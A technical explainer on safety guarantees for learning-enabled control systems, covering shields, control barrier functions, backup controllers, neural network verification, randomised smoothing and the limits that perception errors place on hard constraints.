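Suppose a road is divided into cells, and a vehicle moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one, then moves at the new speed. It crashes if it reaches the obstacle's cell. The table shows what happens to each state.

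| Cells to the obstacle | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | deleted in round 1 | deleted in round 1 |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | deleted in round 1 |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | deleted in round 2 |
| 4 or more | safe | safe | safe | safe |

At speed 3 and two cells from the obstacle, even braking moves the vehicle two cells, so it crashes and round 1 deletes that state. At speed 3 and three cells away, braking avoids an immediate crash but leaves the vehicle one cell away at speed 2. Round 1 has already deleted that resulting state, so round 2 deletes the state that led to it. Round 3 deletes nothing.

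The shield then allows an action only if it leads to a surviving state. A vehicle four cells away at speed 2 may brake or keep its speed but may not accelerate, because that would put it one cell away at speed 3.

If the environment can respond to an action in several ways, the action is safe only if the system can keep obeying its safety rule after every possible response. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) models this as a game in which the environment plays against the system and wins if the rule is broken. In one example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off between 0 and 1, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it. The shield forbids opening it above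 93 litres, even though users would normally draw off some water in the meantime.

The number of states grows quickly as obstacles are added. A model with 100 distances and 50 speeds has 5,000 states, but a second obstacle with its own distance and speed raises this to 25 million. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe a tool that builds shields for standard learning software, and acknowledge that it works only for small state spaces because it lists every state separately. Leaving out details that do not affect safety, such as an obstacle's colour, can reduce the number of states.

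### Filtering the choices or overriding the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning, adapting an earlier idea for enforcing rules on conventional software. Their shield can be placed before the learner, where it gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

A shield that filters the available actions requires a learner that can accept a different list of actions at each step. A shield that overrides the learner's choice works with any learner, including a finished network that nobody can modify, but it complicates training. If the learner chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, the training software can either penalize the learner for choosing to accelerate or assign the reward from braking to acceleration. The second option does not discourage the learner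 from proposing unsafe actions. Even a penalty does not guarantee that the learner will stop proposing them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas without hitting walls, lingering on bombs or, in one of them, meeting an opponent. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. A large penalty for unsafe actions was a poor substitute for a shield, because the learner never reached the best score.
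- A car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield. Without one it was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the video game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing its score.
- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

Shields can help learning because the learner spends less time on actions that end in failure. But the problems studied were small, and the researchers could accurately describe the safety-relevant part of each one. The shields with reported computing times each took about two seconds or less to compute.

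### Limiting each command with a barrier function

Distance and speed vary continuously, and dividing them into cells makes a shield either coarse or very large. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The controller accepts only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all. A system that starts with h = h₀ therefore always has h ≥ h₀e^(−αt), which never drops below zero. According to the definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), h only qualifies as a control barrier function if at least one available command satisfies the inequality in every state.

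For the vehicle on the wet road, let D be the distance that will remain when the next command takes effect, half a second from now, and let v be the speed at that moment. A suitable function is

h = D − v²/10,

which is the distance that would be left over after full braking. If the command produces an acceleration u, then D changes at a rate of −v and v changes at a rate of u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/5. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

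u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

If the vehicle is 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, then D = 15 m and h = 5 m. With α = 1, the limit is −2.5 m/s², so the vehicle must use at least half its braking power. At 15 m and the same speed, h is zero and the vehicle must brake fully. The formula never requires braking harder than 5 m/s² inside the safe set, because h is never negative there.

The constant α determines how early the vehicle slows down. The table gives the highest permitted acceleration, in m/s², at a speed of 10 m/s. Negative numbers mean braking.

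| Distance to the obstacle | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | −1.25 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 25 m | −2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 m | −3.75 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 15 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

At each step, the controller uses the permitted command closest to what the planner requested. If there is only one command, this is the smaller of the request and the limit. If there are several, such as steering and braking, the controller solves a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program.

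Choosing h is difficult because a system can satisfy a safety rule and still be unable to avoid breaking it a moment later. Ames and colleagues began with the rule that the distance to the car in front, in metres, must be at least 1.8 times the speed in m/s. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, exactly 36 m behind a stationary car, and can brake at 8 m/s² without delay. The distance initially shrinks at 20 m/s, but braking reduces the required distance at only 14.4 m/s. The car therefore breaks the rule immediately, even though it can stop in 25 m. To obey the rule all the way to a stop, it needs to begin braking 38 m away. Ames and colleagues solved this by replacing the original set with a smaller one, from which the permitted braking is always enough to keep obeying the rule.

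If engineers overlook such a conflict, the quadratic program may have no solution. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive ways to check in advance which states always leave a usable command, but only for systems with linear equations of motion.

### Switching to a backup controller

In run-time assurance, a complex controller operates the system until a monitor detects that a simple backup controller must take over. Engineers can verify both the monitor and the backup by conventional means.

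The vehicle's backup controller could brake as hard as possible. Before passing on each command, the monitor simulates a tenth of a second of that command followed by full braking. If the simulated vehicle stops in time, the monitor accepts the command. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. Every accepted command leaves the vehicle able to stop in time by braking fully, so the backup is always available at the next check. At 10 m/s, the monitor would let the vehicle keep its speed until it was less than 16 m from the obstacle, when the backup controller would brake fully. A barrier function would slow the vehicle more gradually.

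The monitor only has to simulate one manoeuvre from the current state, so nobody has to calculate the safe set in advance, which may be impractical for a complex system. However, Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations are more sensitive to errors.

The US Air Force uses this method to keep F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The system predicts the path of a standard recovery, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up, and starts the recovery when that path gets too close to the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. It fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system took control and recovered it.

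The backup controller can be complex, even a neural network, if the monitor checks every manoeuvre it proposes. This is because the system can store the last manoeuvre that passed and follow it if the next one fails.

These methods require no assumptions about the network that chooses the actions. Unlike a test record, a shield or backup controller therefore remains valid after engineers retrain or replace the network, and it is no harder to verify when the network is more complex.

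### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee has the form of an "if". If the vehicle starts in its safe set and the assumptions hold, it never leaves.

**The guarantee assumes that the model of motion is correct.** As with the icy road in the first section, a vehicle can obey its rule and still crash if its brakes are weaker than the model assumes. If braking is 4 m/s² instead of 5, a vehicle that starts to brake 15 m from the obstacle hits it at about 4.5 m/s. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues counts any departure from the model as a win for the system, so the shield guarantees nothing after a departure.

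Engineers can learn the model from data, but the guarantee then becomes statistical. Suppose full braking worked in all of 1,000 trials. A shield based on the observed frequency would put the probability of brake failure at zero, but the trials are consistent with a failure probability of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields using the worst probabilities consistent with the data. With high confidence, these shields keep the probability of a violation below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, shields based on the observed frequencies alone could violate the safety requirement.

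*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a barrier function h can still keep a system with bounded disturbances inside a set somewhat larger than the original safe set. If a disturbance lowers dh/dt by up to w, h can fall as far as −w/α. On a slope that reduces braking by 0.5 m/s², w is 1 m/s at a speed of 10 m/s, so with α = 1 the vehicle could end up 1 m short of the distance it needs. Even this assumes that the brakes can deliver more than 5 m/s², because the formula requires it outside the original safe set.

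Planning for the disturbance from the start is safer. If engineers assume braking of only 4.5 m/s², the vehicle has to act at 16.1 m instead of 15 m. But they have to know the largest possible disturbance. If they model wind gusts with a bell curve, which has no maximum, a gust can exceed any bound they choose, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

Enforcing a hard constraint depends on correct information about the system's state. In the *Seaquest* experiment, the learner saw only images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real vehicle has to rely on its own estimates. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation system could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

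A hard constraint prevents a harm only if its rule covers that harm. The submarine's shield covered only oxygen and surfacing too early, so an enemy could still destroy the submarine without any violation. The robot arm's limits applied only to its joints, so the arm could hit someone while keeping every joint within its limits at every step.

### When every action breaks the rule

The guarantee also assumes that a safe action is always available, but changes in the surroundings can leave none. If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead of the vehicle at 10 m/s, no command will prevent a collision, and full braking only reduces the impact speed to 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). The shield must still choose an action, and Pranger and Könighofer's tool falls back on the one with the lowest risk, which here would be to brake. This fallback is sensible, but the hard guarantee no longer applies.

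To keep the guarantee, engineers would have to include the pedestrian in the model. If someone could step out 8 m ahead at any moment, the vehicle must be able to stop within 8 m, which limits its speed to about 6.8 m/s (24 km/h). If someone could step out 1 m ahead, the limit is about 1.5 m/s, or walking pace. Driving that slowly on every street with parked cars would be impractical, so designers have to decide which events the model leaves out.

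Two rules can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and about to leave its permitted airspace. One design deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may avoid the ground by flying out of bounds. This is probably the right choice, but it means the airspace rule is not a hard constraint. Engineers can avoid some conflicts by computing one safe set for all the rules together, although this takes more work.

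When every action carries some risk, a shield that tolerates no risk permits no actions. Pranger and Könighofer's tool therefore also accepts a risk threshold. They tested thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on a robot crossing slippery tiles next to lava. The shielded robot fell into the lava only a few times, whereas the unshielded one learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

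A threshold for each action does not limit the total risk, because small risks add up over many actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the total by giving the whole task a violation budget. Each risky action uses up part of the budget, and the shield allows only actions whose risk fits within what remains.

### The cost of caution

A shield designed for the worst case acts as if that case were about to happen. If the vehicle on the wet road has to allow for ice, on which it can brake at only 2 m/s², it has to start braking 30 m from an obstacle instead of 15 m. Allowing for a steeper slope, a slower brake or a less predictable driver ahead increases the distance further, even though these problems rarely occur together.

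A cautious system may also stop and never start again. If a lorry is parked in the vehicle's lane and a rule forbids crossing the centre line, the vehicle can wait behind the lorry forever without breaking a rule. Kushwaha and Biron list this kind of deadlock among the open problems for barrier functions. Waiting can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing.

Perfect compliance is not evidence that a system is useful. In one robot experiment, Ma and colleagues kept the safety layer active but stopped the network from learning how the layer shortened its movements. The robot still obeyed every limit at every step, but its success rate at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%.

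The designers of the F-16 system were so concerned about over-caution that they ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers in 1995 asked them to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably be enough to make pilots turn it off.

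## Proving properties of the neural network itself

A shield treats the network as a black box, so it works whatever the network does. But a trained network is a fixed formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple non-linear steps. In principle, a computer can prove how that formula behaves on every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested.

### What a verifier proves

A network verifier is a program that receives a network f, a region of inputs D and a condition C on the output. It tries to prove that

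for all x in D, f(x) satisfies C.

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in the specified set whose output breaks the required property) or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Engineers can accept a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown", but not an unsound one, because it may report a false property as true.

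Like the hard claim in the first section, the result contains neither ε nor δ.

### A two-neuron network by hand

Suppose a tiny network receives the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, and outputs a braking command b, where 0 means no braking and 1 means full braking. It has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero, a step known as ReLU:

n₁ = max(0, 3 − d/20)

n₂ = max(0, 2 − d/20)

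b = n₁ − n₂

The engineers want to prove the 40 m rule, which here means that b = 1 for every d from 0 to 40. The simplest method, interval propagation, carries a range of values through the network one step at a time:

1. d lies between 0 and 40, so d/20 lies between 0 and 2.
2. n₁ therefore lies between 1 and 3, and n₂ between 0 and 2.
3. b is at least 1 − 2 = −1 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

This range is correct but useless. A value of −1 would require n₁ to be 1, which happens only at 40 m, and n₂ to be 2 at the same time, which happens only at 0 m. Interval propagation does not account for both neurons receiving the same distance.

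Splitting the region into slices 1 m wide tightens the bound, because each neuron varies by only 0.05 within a slice, so b is at least 0.95. Checking all forty slices therefore proves that the network always commands at least 95% braking, and finer slices bring the bound closer to 100% without reaching it. With five inputs, however, cutting each range into 40 slices gives about 100 million pieces.

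A better method keeps each neuron as a formula in d for as long as possible. Neither formula goes below zero in this region, so

b = (3 − d/20) − (2 − d/20) = 1,

which proves the rule exactly. If training had left the second neuron with a constant of 2.1 instead of 2, the same calculation would give b = 0.9, and the verifier could return any distance in the region, such as 30 m, as a counterexample.

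Neurons that can switch within the region make verification difficult. If the region ran from 0 to 60 m, n₂ would be positive below 40 m and zero above it, and the verifier would have to treat the two cases separately or enclose both between straight lines. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the rest of such a network is linear arithmetic, which standard solvers handle easily, but that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Verifiers avoid most of them because many neurons cannot switch within a small region and one good bound can rule out many cases. The strongest current tools combine these linear bounds with case splitting and run on graphics processors.

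### Collision avoidance with five inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons, to choose turn advice. The networks' inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, so engineers can write a specification in physical terms. One property, which an investigator could check against a radar log, is that the network must not report that the way is clear when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

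*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could check such properties on these networks by splitting cases only when needed. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter in which the network violates the property, and random testing could take centuries to reach it.

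These properties concern a single piece of advice. Proving that two aircraft never collide also requires a model of how they move while the networks issue one piece of advice after another. The proof takes the five numbers as given, so it does not help if a sensor has measured the other aircraft's position wrongly.

Verifiers can also check a learned version of the barrier function from the previous section. In one competition benchmark, a network represents a safety certificate for a system with two to six state variables, and the certificate must hold in every state. The best tools proved six of the 12 certificates and refuted the other six. In a similar benchmark for a small drone, the winning tool proved 68 stability properties and refuted 12. However, the drone benchmark used a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion instead of the real equations, so the proofs apply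 to the approximation.

### Images without a specification

To prove that the vehicle's network never misses a pedestrian, the engineers would have to define the region D of all input images that contain one, and nobody knows how to do that. A formula that picked out exactly those images would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the engineers would not need the network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that one reason to use machine learning is that nobody can program the function directly.

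Verifiers therefore usually prove local robustness instead. They prove that the network gives the same answer for an image x and for every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most a small amount, often one or two brightness levels out of 255. This doesn't prove that the answer is correct. If the network overlooks a pedestrian in x, a proof of robustness shows that it overlooks the same pedestrian in every nearby image.

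The regions are also tiny. One competition benchmark covers small movements of a camera indoors, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. Three million such regions would be needed to cover a vehicle's approach from 100 m to 40 m from one obstacle on one road in one kind of light.

Another benchmark is closer to the vehicle's own task. It uses a second network, called a generator, which takes a distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a road image with a car at that distance. Joining the generator to a network that estimates distance from the image makes the specification easy to write, because the estimate must be close to the distance requested. The winning tool proved this for eight of 21 small regions, refuted it for 12 and left one undecided. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can draw. If it can't draw a tanker lorry with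 a mirror finish, the proofs leave that lorry out, just as an inaccurate simulator would.

### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

The table shows results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Distance in generated images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
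| Small camera movements | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Across the main track, the tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the transformers, yet the tool settled every query about it, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The percentages of queries settled are not representative of networks in general, because the transformer and 100-class benchmarks exclude the easiest cases.

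On ordinary test images, verifiers have proved robustness for only some of the images that a network classifies correctly. One network, trained to be easy to verify, correctly classified 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs. The verifier proved the network both correct and robust to changes of two brightness levels on 66% of the photographs, and ran out of time on another 6.6%. Networks trained to withstand changes of eight levels classified fewer than 58% of images correctly, and about 35% of images had a proof.

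Each proof is exact, but the 66% was measured on test images, so it has the same limits as any other test result when applied to future images.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get a local guarantee without analysing the network by building a new classifier around it. This smoothed classifier adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of an image, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common answer.

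Suppose the network would answer "obstacle" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then answers "obstacle" for every image closer to the original than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R = 2.33σ.

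The proof is based on the worst possible network. An attacker who alters the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in some direction. The network is wrong on 1% of the original cloud, and in the worst case that 1% is the part more than 2.33σ from the centre in the direction of the shift. Even then, the attacker has to move the centre by 2.33σ before the network is wrong on half the copies. The proof needs no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. The bound cannot be improved using p alone, because a network could have its errors in the worst place.

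Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. If all n noisy copies give the same answer, then with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≥ δ^(1/n),

which is the zero-failure formula again. With 100,000 copies and δ = 0.001, p is at least 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives a similar figure, of roughly 100,000 samples for 4σ. A radius of 6σ would take about 7 billion.

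The result combines the two kinds of guarantee. It covers every change smaller than R, but there is a chance of up to δ that the certificate is wrong. Reducing δ from 0.001 to one in a billion only triples the number of copies needed. Engineers also don't have to worry about whether test data match real use, because they choose the noise themselves and can generate as much as they can process. They do need a trustworthy random number generator, since an attacker who tampers with it can undermine the certificate. The smoothed classifier also has to estimate the most common answer by sampling every time it runs, which adds another small chance of error.

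When Cohen and colleagues published the method, it was the only one that could certify networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and its predictions were certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of 4 brightness levels in each of 1,000 pixels, which is far less than the change in the image when a pedestrian takes one step to the side.

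### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but a vehicle's computer rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order between runs. SoftSign, a function used in some networks, never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025). *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate a robustness proof.

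For ordinary networks, the effect of floating-point arithmetic is very small. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that bounds how fast a network's scores can change, then checks that the winning score is far enough ahead. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the standard tests allow changes of 0.141 to 0.3.

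Someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every neuron in one layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network still classified 98.3% of test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 out of 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same change to a classifier of small photographs produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, which every verifier they tested failed to detect.

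Murray's new certifier bounds the rounding error separately and requires a correspondingly larger lead for the winning score. It rejects all the false certificates that the searches found and, on most of the networks, few valid ones. It takes milliseconds per image. Its proof assumes standard rounding rules, so engineers have to check that the vehicle's processor and software follow them.

Verifiers can themselves have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers marked as incorrect one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with no incorrect answers. Errors can also go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, compared with 123 for the winner, and nobody found a counterexample to any of them. ACT may be better at transformers,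 but the benchmark contains too few false properties to expose an unsound tool. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### From local proofs to a statistical guarantee

A set of local proofs does not provide a failure probability for the vehicle, because it leaves out how often each kind of image occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, add that information. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

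probability of misclassification = Σ (share of demands in the cell) × (share of the cell that the network gets wrong).

One approach divides the possible inputs into small cells and measures the share of inputs in each cell that the network gets wrong. It prefers this to a yes-or-no answer because a single counterexample makes a cell "not robust", even if the network errs on only one in a trillion of its inputs. The share is a reasonable measure when errors arise by chance, but an attacker needs only one counterexample. The cells have to be very small because every input in a cell must have the same correct answer. For images, there are far too many cells to examine, so engineers have to estimate the total error from a sample.

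Bensalem and colleagues build on this work and argue that existing methods cannot give provable guarantees for systems with learned components, for several reasons. Exact verifiers could handle only small networks or a few changing inputs, and approximate ones reached about 10,000 hidden neurons. The number of neurons that tests activate is only weakly related to the number of faults they find. Failures are so easy to find in neural networks that nobody can plausibly argue that a network is free of faults, as engineers sometimes can for simple conventional software. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible because perception has no specification and the environment is unpredictable. The 2026 competition has since exceeded their figure for network size, but perception still has no specification.

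One proposed approach has two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, to learn how errors in the learned component affect it. They then analyse that component in detail, together with a monitor that checks each input. The goal is an ordinary statistical guarantee, with an ε and a δ.

The monitor has no specification to check against, so it relies on examples. Engineers record the network's internal features for many inputs, group similar ones and enclose each group in a box, defined by a range for each feature. The monitor accepts a new decision if its features fall in a positive box, where the network handled the examples correctly, and rejects it if they fall in a negative box, where the network did not. The method then bounds how often the network is wrong within a box and how often the monitor misjudges whether an input belongs to one.

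Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work, so the method does not yet provide a guarantee. It would also need a lot of data. They suggest bounding the error within a box with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) examples when no errors are observed. At 95% confidence, each box that needs its own bound would require 1.5 million examples for ε = 10⁻³ and 1.5 trillion for ε = 10⁻⁶. The zero-failure formula would reduce the second figure to three million.

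## When a hard constraint depends on a learned predictor

A shield keeps the vehicle to its rule as long as the distance it receives is right, and no verifier can yet prove that a camera network's distances are right. Together these facts limit what a hard rule can promise:

1. The controller checks the rule against its state estimate, because it has no other access to the true distance.
2. The network that produces the estimate sometimes overestimates the distance by more than the controller's margin.
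3. When it does, the controller can obey the rule on the estimate while the vehicle breaks it on the road.
4. The guarantee about the road is therefore only as good as the engineers' knowledge of how often such errors happen, and that knowledge comes from data.

Suppose the controller subtracts a margin m from every estimate, and its shield is correct whenever the network overestimates by no more than m. Then

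Pr(the vehicle breaks the rule) ≤ Pr(overestimate > m).

If engineers show with confidence 1 − δ that the right-hand side is at most ε, the left-hand side is also at most ε with the same confidence, so the network's error bound holds for the hard rule.

The rule is still useful. With a shield, engineers only have to study large overestimates of distance near obstacles, rather than every way the planner could cause a collision. Many errors are also harmless, since overestimating the distance to an obstacle 200 m away does not affect when the vehicle brakes.

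The argument depends on its second premise. A proof that the network never overestimates by more than m would give a hard guarantee about the road, provided the model of the vehicle's motion is correct. Nobody has such a proof for perception from images, because perception has no specification.

### A monitor that worked as designed

The problem is older than neural networks. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) discuss simple monitors that check complex systems and trigger a fallback. They call a monitor perfect if it would never fail, however long it ran. Engineers may be able to argue that a simple monitor is probably perfect, but the property its designers chose for it to check may still be a poor sign of the event they care about.

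Their example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, on 12 May 1997. One of its monitors was designed to treat physically implausible data, including any roll rate above 40 degrees per second, as a sign of a fault in the data buses that connect the aircraft's electronics. During a series of stalls, the aircraft actually rolled faster than that. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

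The monitor had done what its specification required. Littlewood and Rushby considered extending the idea of perfection to the monitored property, but rejected it. A property such as "the roll rate is implausible" is a model of something outside the computer. How well it matches reality varies from one demand to the next, so it should be treated as a matter of reliability, with a failure probability. They see little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor for a property that is a poor indicator.

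Flight 903 also shows that erring on the side of caution can be dangerous. The vehicle has the same problem if its network falsely detects an obstacle and the shield brakes hard on a motorway.

Choosing a better property to monitor can help. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A faulty computer had been sending correct pumping commands that never reached the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel in the engines' tanks, but, probably to avoid false alarms, the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier and seems unlikely to raise false ones.

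A monitor relies on sensors to check even a well-chosen property. If it shares them with the main system, one bad reading can make both fail. Littlewood and Rushby's bound on the rate of undetected failures has a separate term for shared parts, and proving the monitor correct does not reduce that term. For example, a shield that reads the same distance estimate as the planner cannot detect when the planner acts on an error in that estimate.

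### Assuming a worst-case error

Engineers can try to remove the problem by assuming a maximum error and widening the margin to match. A measurement-robust control barrier function applies this to the barrier functions described earlier. The controller accepts only commands that satisfy the barrier condition in every state consistent with the measurement.

On the wet road, the vehicle travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 20 m away had 5 m to spare after full braking, and the barrier function required it to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the distance estimate can be up to 3 m too high, the vehicle may have only 2 m to spare, and the limit becomes

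5 × (2/10 − 1) = −4 m/s².

Full braking now starts at an estimated 18 m instead of 15 m. If the error never exceeds 3 m, the guarantee about the road is as hard as the original one.

Someone still has to certify the 3 m figure. The maker of a conventional sensor may be able to derive a maximum error from the device's physics. For a neural network, the maximum error has to come from test data, so it has an ε and a δ. It may also be too large to use, like the earlier margin of over 200 m needed to allow for rare undetected obstacles.

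In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) show how designers choose such a bound. They simulated small drones on crossing routes over a city. Each drone had to stay 100 m from the others and could only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. An adversary distorted the drones' satellite navigation by up to 60 m along each axis and 2 m/s in speed, scaled by a severity between 0 and 1. A drone cannot measure the severity in flight, so the designers pick an assumed maximum. If they assume 0.5, the filter allows for position errors of up to 30 m along each axis. If the true severity is 0.7, the errors can reach 42 m, which is more than the filter allows for.

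Assuming the full severity can also leave the filter with no command that satisfies the barrier condition. Two drones that appear to be 200 m apart along one axis could each be 60 m closer, so the filter has to treat them as 80 m apart, already inside the 100 m limit. If no command satisfies the condition, the filter picks the one that violates it least.

Zongo and Wei compared two uses of the same worst-case calculation. Overruling the learned policy with a barrier function had a negligible effect on near-collisions. Giving the policy the worst-case positions and letting it choose its own response reduced them by 90%. This second approach imposes no hard constraint, since nothing limits how the policy responds. The result comes from one learned policy with three available commands, so it is weak evidence about barrier functions for vehicles that can also steer or brake hard.

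### Actions that are safe in every plausible state

A fixed bound treats a clear image and a foggy one alike. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, let the images decide how cautious the shield should be. Their conformal shield works in three steps:

1. Before use, a computer works out, for every state and action, the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps that the system could achieve after taking that action. The shield for perfect perception allows the action if this probability is at most λ.
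2. At run time, conformal prediction turns each image into a set of states that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α.
3. The conformal shield allows an action only if the first shield allows it in every state in the set.

In the earlier grid example, a vehicle at speed 2 may keep its speed if the obstacle is four or five cells away but must brake if it is three cells away. If the predicted set contains all three distances, the shield allows only braking.

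If the set contains the true state, an allowed action is also allowed in the true state. The intended guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − α, the risk after the chosen action is at most λ. Scarbro and colleagues call this guarantee local because it concerns one action at a time. It also relies on the optimistic assumption that, from the next step onwards, the system will perceive perfectly and make the safest choices available.

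Scarbro and colleagues do not prove even this guarantee, because their calibration data come from a system without the shield. Adding the shield changes which images the system sees, just as the merging vehicle's planner changed which gaps it drove into, so exchangeability fails. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

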